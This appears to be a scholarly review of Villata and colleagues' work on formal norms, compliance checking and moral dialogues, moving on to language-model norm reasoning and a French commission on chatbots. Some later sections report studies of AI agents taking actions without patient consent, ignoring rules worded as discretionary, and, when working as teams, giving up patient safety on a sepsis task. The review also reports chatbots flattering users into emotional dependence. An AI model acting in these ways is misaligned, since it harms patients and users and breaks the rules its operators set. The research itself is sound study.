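This work produced two tools. One, LIVE, which Governatori, Lam and colleagues present in *Checking Licenses Compatibility between Vocabularies and Data*, checks whether a dataset's licence is compatible with the licences of the vocabularies it uses (shared sets of terms for describing data), and answers yes or no. In tests on eight pairs of licences, the check took between 3 and 9 milliseconds, but all eight pairs were compatible, so the tests don't show whether LIVE detects conflicts. On ten large datasets, the whole process took from under 3 to almost 15 seconds,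 nearly all of it spent finding the licences, and LIVE had anything to compare for only two of the datasets. It is also legally unclear what crediting a vocabulary would involve.

*Licentia*, by Cardellino, Villata and colleagues, helps people publishing data who know what terms they want but not which licence to choose. The user selects permissions, obligations and prohibitions, and the tool compares them with more than 50 licences. It first lists the licences that include all the chosen terms, then compatible ones that leave some out. The team had not yet evaluated it with users. A later demonstration, DICE's *Relicensing Combined Datasets*, combines the permissions, requirements and prohibitions of the datasets' licences to find a licence suitable for republishing the data.

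### Checking a company's procedures

A company's duties arise and lapse as its staff work through a case, whereas licences can be compared term by term. In *Semantic Business Process Regulatory Compliance Checking Using LegalRuleML*, Governatori, Hashmi and colleagues (2016) extended a compliance checker called Regorous and tested it on complaint handling at an Australian telecommunications company.

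They encoded the industry's consumer code in LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules that can link each rule to its source. It has separate statement types for definitions, duties, penalties and priorities between rules. It also makes amendments easier to manage. The 2012 and 2016 versions of the code were mostly the same, so each unchanged rule needed to appear only once, and a list for each version showed which rules belonged to it.

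The code handles the vague term "complaint" more simply than the fuzzy model does. A customer's first call to report a fault is not a complaint unless the customer wants the company to treat it as one. If the company is unsure, it must ask the customer and rely on the answer. This gives a checker a yes or no, but it works only where there is someone to ask.

A business process is a flow chart of tasks, and each route through it is called a trace. Staff label every task with its effects. For instance, the task "Record Complaint" records the issue and the resolution the customer wants. Regorous then follows each trace, and at each task it:

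1. adds the task's effects to the earlier ones, replacing any that conflict;
2. works out which obligations these effects trigger;
3. adds those obligations to the ones carried over from earlier tasks;
4. marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the company has compensated for any violation.

The process is compliant if every obligation on every trace is fulfilled or compensated. It is weakly compliant if at least one trace meets this standard. A company that always breaks a rule and always provides the prescribed compensation therefore counts as compliant. That may be fine for a late delivery followed by a refund, but a regulator might not accept it for a wrongful disconnection. For such norms, users need to look at the violations as well as the overall result.

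The pilot lasted six weeks and involved the regulator and a company with about 70,000 customers. A legal knowledge engineer spent about two weeks encoding the chapter on complaints, which has roughly 100 paragraphs and relies on some 120 defined terms. This produced 176 statements, 33 of them definitions, and seven statements giving one rule priority over another. The regulator judged the encoding a suitable interpretation of the code.

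The company had no formal process models, so its staff learned to draw them in workshops. After a morning of instruction, they labelled the tasks in an afternoon. Regorous found breaches that the company already knew about and others that were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. Checking the largest of the six final models, which had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop, and checking the smaller ones took seconds.

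This is better evidence than the licence work offers, because the tool found real problems in a real company. But there was only one company, and Governatori and colleagues do not report how many breaches Regorous missed. They explain that if staff forget to label a task with an effect that fulfils an obligation, Regorous reports a false violation, which staff can correct. If staff leave out an effect that triggers an obligation, the obligation never arises, which is more worrying because the process then looks compliant. To guard against this, Regorous prompts users to justify every rule that the process never triggered.

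### Publishing norms as linked data

Gandon, Governatori and Villata (2017), in *Normative Requirements as Linked Data*, tried to do some of this checking with standard web technology. They created a vocabulary for describing obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and for recording whether someone has violated a requirement or compensated for the violation. The vocabulary also distinguishes kinds of obligation. Its online documentation, Gandon's *Normative Requirements Vocabulary*, defines an achievement, for instance, as an obligation that a person fulfils by doing the required thing at least once.

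In one example, the speed limit is 90 km/h. Tom violates it by driving at 100, while Jim obeys it by driving at 90. OWL, the web's standard language for defining categories, cannot keep these situations separate because its definitions cannot refer to separate groups of facts. Gandon and colleagues therefore store each situation as its own group of facts and check it with SPARQL, a query language. One query records a violation for drivers above 90, and another records compliance for drivers at or below 90. In a second example, staff must wear a badge on site. Steve is there from 9:30 but his badge record starts at 10:30, so he breaks the rule.

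Gandon and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept, and the output they show covers only the two drivers. The example queries check violation and compliance but not compensation. The norm's data identifies it as a prohibition but describes what it prohibits only in a text label. The number 90 used in the check is in the query, so another program that downloaded the norm could not enforce it without that query or a new one. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) uses similar technology to represent conflicting norms when none is stronger than the others.

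### From legal text to rules

The main bottleneck is turning legal text into formal rules. Governatori and colleagues call it the "showstopper" in their account of the telecommunications pilot, where encoding a single chapter took two weeks. The company's experts also needed time to understand LegalRuleML, and were much better at using encoded documents than at creating them. For licences, Cabrio, Palmero Aprosio and Villata had already built a program in 2014 that generates machine-readable versions from ordinary text, and Cardellino and colleagues planned to add an improved version of it to Licentia. Licences are relatively easy to encode because many use the same few terms, while regulations have more definitions, exceptions and cross-references.

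Even careful experts can leave out part of a norm when they formalize it. The telecommunications code forbids a supplier to cancel a customer's service "only because" the customer took an unresolved complaint to an outside body. In the formal rule that Governatori and colleagues print, the supplier must not end the service if there is a complaint, the supplier has not resolved it, and the customer has gone to outside dispute resolution. The rule omits "only because", so unless another rule makes an exception, Regorous would report a violation even if the supplier disconnected the customer for not paying the bill.

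Language models can draft rules like this in seconds, which could save much of the two weeks of encoding. Someone would still have to compare each draft with the legal text, because a rule can be well formed and look right but lack a condition. Scoring the drafts by how closely they match an expert's version would not be enough, because the expert can make mistakes too. Here the expert left out "only because", so a draft that correctly kept it would score lower.

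## Values, agent design and today's language models

*Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri, Villata and two colleagues, 2018) models how a society chooses its norms, whereas a compliance checker tests conduct against norms already chosen. In the model, agents debate which rules they should all live by, and the result depends on the moral principle used to decide the debate.

### Agents that choose their own rules

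A moral theory in this model is a set of if-then rules plus a ranking for cases where two rules conflict. A legal code could have the same format. The theory counts as morally justified because of how the agents arrived at it.

Each theory has a score for society as a whole and a score for each agent, which represents how well that agent would do if everyone followed the rules. The scores can come from the rules or from their conclusions. Either way, the program first builds arguments from the rules and works out which arguments survive attack, so a rule that others always override adds nothing to the scores.

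The dialogue starts from an arbitrary theory and runs in rounds. In each round, agents propose theories and a choice function selects one, which becomes the current theory. The dialogue ends when nobody proposes anything. Governatori and colleagues define four choice functions:

- Total welfare selects the theory with the highest score for society, as a rule utilitarian would.
- Maximin selects the theory under which the worst-off agent does best, a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended.
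- Pareto choice selects a theory that no other proposal beats. One theory beats another if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off.
- Impartial choice draws a theory at random.

Their example has three agents: one with a high salary, one who is rich from evading tax, and one with a low income.

| Rules | Society | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
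| Crackdown: higher taxes on the rich, severe punishment for evasion, subsidies for the poor | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Compromise: higher taxes on the rich, subsidies, shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Amnesty for tax evaders | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Total welfare leads to the crackdown and maximin to the compromise. The paper says that Pareto choice leads to the amnesty, but by its own definition Pareto choice could lead to any of the three proposals, since none of them beats another. The amnesty stands out only because it leaves nobody worse off than under the current rules. That is an awkward test for a moral theory, because it rules out any reform that leaves the tax evader worse off.

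The paper also states that if the agents keep the current theory among the proposals in every round (except the last, which has no proposals), the final theory is guaranteed to be the best that anyone proposed. This is correct for total welfare and maximin, where the score can never fall from one round to the next, but not for Pareto choice. Suppose the agents move from the current rules to the amnesty. Someone then proposes the crackdown, which Pareto choice may select because the low earner gains from it. Next, someone proposes returning to the old rules, which Pareto choice may also select because the high earner prefers them to the crackdown. If the dialogue stops there, the agents end with the rules they started with, although the amnesty would have made one of them better off and none worse off.

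Governatori and colleagues do not prove a complexity theorem. They only remark that scoring every subset of a theory's rules would be inefficient. A set of 20 rules has more than a million subsets. They hope that dialogues will allow better search strategies but leave these to later work.

The random draw is meant to imitate Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own place in society, but it does so poorly. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor still has reason to reject a terrible proposal, while a random draw is as likely to select that proposal as any other. Drawing at random makes more sense for breaking ties, which the paper also suggests. The scores matter more than how the draw is used, but the model takes them as given, so the evader's gains from an amnesty count in the same way as the low earner's gains from a subsidy.

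*Modelling Dialogues for Optimal Legislation* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2019) adapts the model to parliaments. Coalitions of legislators now propose adding rules to existing law or removing them, and can regroup during the debate. The paper adds a test from economics, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which a change passes if the winners could in theory compensate the losers, though the formalism cannot represent the compensation. It also adds two constraints: a majority must back the selected proposal, and the change to existing law should be as small as possible. In one example, removing one rule raises total welfare from 2 to 12 and removing two raises it to 32, but the second constraint selects the single removal. A later paper without Villata, Governatori and Rotolo's *Legislative Dialogues with Incomplete Information*, lets coalitions keep some of their knowledge private.

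### Should agents reason about ethics at all?

The dialogue model assumes that software agents should have moral rules to reason with. *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018), which Villata also co-wrote, questions this assumption. The paper has 19 authors and came out of a discussion day at a 2017 conference on multi-agent systems. It summarises individual contributions from several participants but none from Villata, so its joint position is not evidence of her personal view.

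Dignum and colleagues argue for building ethical reasoning into agents because agents were beginning to make their own decisions in transport, health care and finance, and people will trust them only if the agents can explain those decisions in terms of values. One alternative is human supervision, but the supervisor needs enough information to know when to step in. Another is regimentation, such as having a road control the cars on it, but this is available only in some places. Dignum and colleagues also expect that programming ethics into machines would help people understand ethics.

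Their doubts are at least as substantial. Society would need some proof that a machine can reason ethically, and nobody agrees on what would count as proof. A court cannot fine or imprison a computer, so responsibility has to stay with the people who design, deploy and use it. Most research on norms for agents assumes a fixed set of norms, but technology is changing what people find acceptable. One participant, Gonzalo Génova, objected that a machine following a code of conduct, whether programmed or learned, still lacks the more basic ability to recognise a human being as worthy of respect. Another, Matthijs Smakman, doubted that robots need moral concepts, since people use these partly to motivate each other and a robot could instead have a concept of what promotes well-being.

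The paper ends with next steps, such as a position outline for programmers. It narrows the question in its subtitle but does not answer it. Dignum and colleagues expect machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only in special circumstances, such as when two principles conflict. That role is modest and sensible, and close to what the formal work on conflicts between ranked norms can supply.

They thought that machines could not make complex ethical decisions case by case and would depend on general rules for some time. That forecast has held up poorly, since agents built on language models now respond to individual cases in ordinary language. Developers mostly state rules in plain sentences and train the models to follow them. Anthropic, for instance, has a written constitution for its Claude models.

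### How well language models reason about norms

A model trained in this way has no separate component that derives obligations, so researchers have to test whether it draws the right conclusions. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 short problems about obligation and permission. In one type, the model must judge whether something obligatory is therefore permitted. In another, it must judge whether something that is not permitted is therefore not obligatory. These inferences are logically equivalent, but even the best models tested often accepted one and rejected the other. Like people, the models were also more likely to go wrong when a conclusion contradicted common sense.

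Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of English. One test item goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Many people would reject that step, because "can choose to" suggests they may also choose not to. Logic and ordinary usage differ in other cases too. In standard deontic logic, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", but hardly anyone would accept the second statement as advice. Ozeki and colleagues include such cases to see whether models follow the logic or the usage.

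Real statutes are a harder test. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model could either answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and let a program compute the answer. The second method is much like the earlier approach of Villata and her co-authors, except that the language model encodes the rules and facts.

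Neither answering directly nor writing Prolog was better overall. On the hardest baggage problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6% right when answering directly and 86% when it wrote Prolog after seeing worked examples. Without the examples, Prolog did not help. On the hardest yes-or-no tax questions, the same model scored 70 out of 100 when answering directly and 29 with Prolog and examples. Many of the failed programs ran without error but returned a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the hardest tax calculations, 44%. All these models date from 2025, and the hard sets contain only 28 to 80 problems each, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error models make than to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

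Two papers from June 2026 examine where language models have difficulty with statutes. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up statutes when needed. This improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while using far more text. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5.2, were good at finding the norms in a statute but much worse at reconstructing exceptions nested inside other exceptions. Argumentation handles such nested exceptions well once somebody has encoded them, as in the case of Anna's expired staff pass.

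### Knowing a rule and following it

An agent can know a norm and still violate it, so drawing the right conclusion is not enough. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients, for example by arranging appointments and the release of medical records. In 76% of runs, the agents read the instructions on when to get consent. Of those runs, 29% still included an action without the required permission, such as scheduling care that the patient had not agreed to. Runs with a violation took slightly more steps on average than other runs of the same model on the same case, so the agents were not skipping permission to save effort. When a model repeated a case, it also tended to miss the same permission again.

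The wording of a rule and the penalty for breaking it make a large difference to whether AI agents comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied both for two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash. When the rule was a command, both models complied every time, with or without a fine. When the wording left compliance to the agent's discretion, neither ever complied without a fine. A small fine raised compliance to 74% for GPT-OSS and 32% for Qwen, and a medium fine raised it to 100% for both. Under this wording, though, an agent that doesn't comply has arguably broken no rule. When the rule was presented as information, Qwen complied every time without a fine but only 84% of the time with a small one. This recalls the older finding that fines can weaken the motive to comply, but it comes from one model in one condition.

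Teams of agents also raise the problem of who should apply a norm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

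Teams sacrificed much more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. Greater capability did not consistently widen or narrow the gap, since the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Much of the sepsis gap came from coders who kept to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix the dangers they found.

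Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and share it with every coder. Averaged across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points over an ordinary team, but the effect was uneven. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised it by 26 points. Doing both raised it by 32 points and was the only approach that worked reliably. The lead helped mainly because somebody now tested the program and fixed it. The specification hardly affected testing but seems to have made each agent more cautious.

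Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. This is good evidence for the long-standing practice in normative multi-agent systems of recording who has each obligation as well as what it requires. Under the 2009 method for designing agent systems, for example, the designer had to do this for every norm and every agent. The sepsis task also gave the agents two incompatible goals without ranking them, so the experiment partly measured how each team or agent ranked them. A designer using prioritised norms would have had to choose the ranking openly.

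### What a safety instruction can cost

Two years earlier, Villata and her co-authors had found in *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo et al., 2024) that a written safety instruction can make a model's arguments worse. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, write replies to posts from a white supremacist forum, with and without a guardrail. The guardrail was a short instruction to be careful, respectful and truthful and to avoid harmful content. They chose Mistral because it apparently had no safety training, so they could add or remove the guardrail by itself.

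Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. Replies written with the guardrail averaged 3.04 for cogency (the amount and logic of the supporting arguments), and those written without it averaged 3.38. The two sets were about equally polite, and an automatic filter rated both as almost entirely safe. With the guardrail, the model more often denounced the post and called for a fairer society, and less often answered the post's argument.

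Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that developers should keep guardrails but calibrate them better, even for a task whose purpose is to counter hatred. The difference in cogency is modest, and a result for one small model with a one-paragraph instruction may not hold for current models, which learn much of their caution in training. But the 2026 team experiments, which used far stronger models, suggest a related effect. The safety document in those experiments also worked mostly by making agents more cautious, and the extra caution cost money because safety and savings conflicted in the task.

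### Explicit norms against trained judgement

The main advantage of explicit norms is that people can inspect them. The program that opens O'Reilly's window can show the reasons for its answer, and a designer who dislikes that answer can find the priority number that produced it. A language model can also write an explanation, often a more readable one, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Developers who change a sentence in a model's written rules have to run new tests to find out what else has changed in its behavior.

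A language model, however, can judge whether an electric scooter is a vehicle without anyone first listing the scooter's features, and it can do the same for a device invented after the rule was written. It can also read a consumer code as published, whereas the formal systems can only handle what someone has encoded. This advantage is nearly decisive for an open-ended assistant, since nobody could encode every norm it might need. The case for explicit norms is much stronger where the rules are few and stable and a violation is serious. The consent rules in *BABA-Bench* are a good example, because a simple check could stop an agent from booking an appointment until somebody had recorded the patient's agreement.

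### Rules for AI as a public question

Villata now also works on the rules that governments might set for AI. In the CNRS interview *IA : tous vulnérables* (November 2026), she says that her research has always been multidisciplinary and connected with law, and that this is why she joined France's pilot committee on digital ethics in 2019. In 2025 she joined both its permanent successor and the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), a council that informs public debate on digital technology. She links her place on the council to her more recent research, which uses AI to analyse political speech, hate speech and propaganda.

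In February 2026 the French minister for AI and digital affairs asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique to set up a commission on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. Villata co-chaired it with two professors of psychiatry, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard. After 55 hearings, the commission produced a report with 18 recommendations, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protecting without preventing"), which came out on 10 November.

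The commission found that chatbots that imitate people too closely and flatter their users can make them emotionally dependent, and that AI companions are a particular risk. It considers minors especially vulnerable and holds that users and the people around them should not be responsible for protection. CNRS summarises the report as a call to remove all "affective bias" from these systems, a phrase that is its own and not a quotation from Villata. In the interview, Villata describes the commission's purpose as continuing a national discussion about the effects of digital technology on democracy.

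A norm against emotionally engaging design would apply to the companies that build chatbots, so it would be clearer who has to comply than with a general appeal to use AI responsibly. But the term "emotionally engaging" would be hard to apply. A chatbot that claims to be in love with a lonely teenager is a clear case, while one that remembers a user's birthday is closer to a borderline case, like the scooter in the park.
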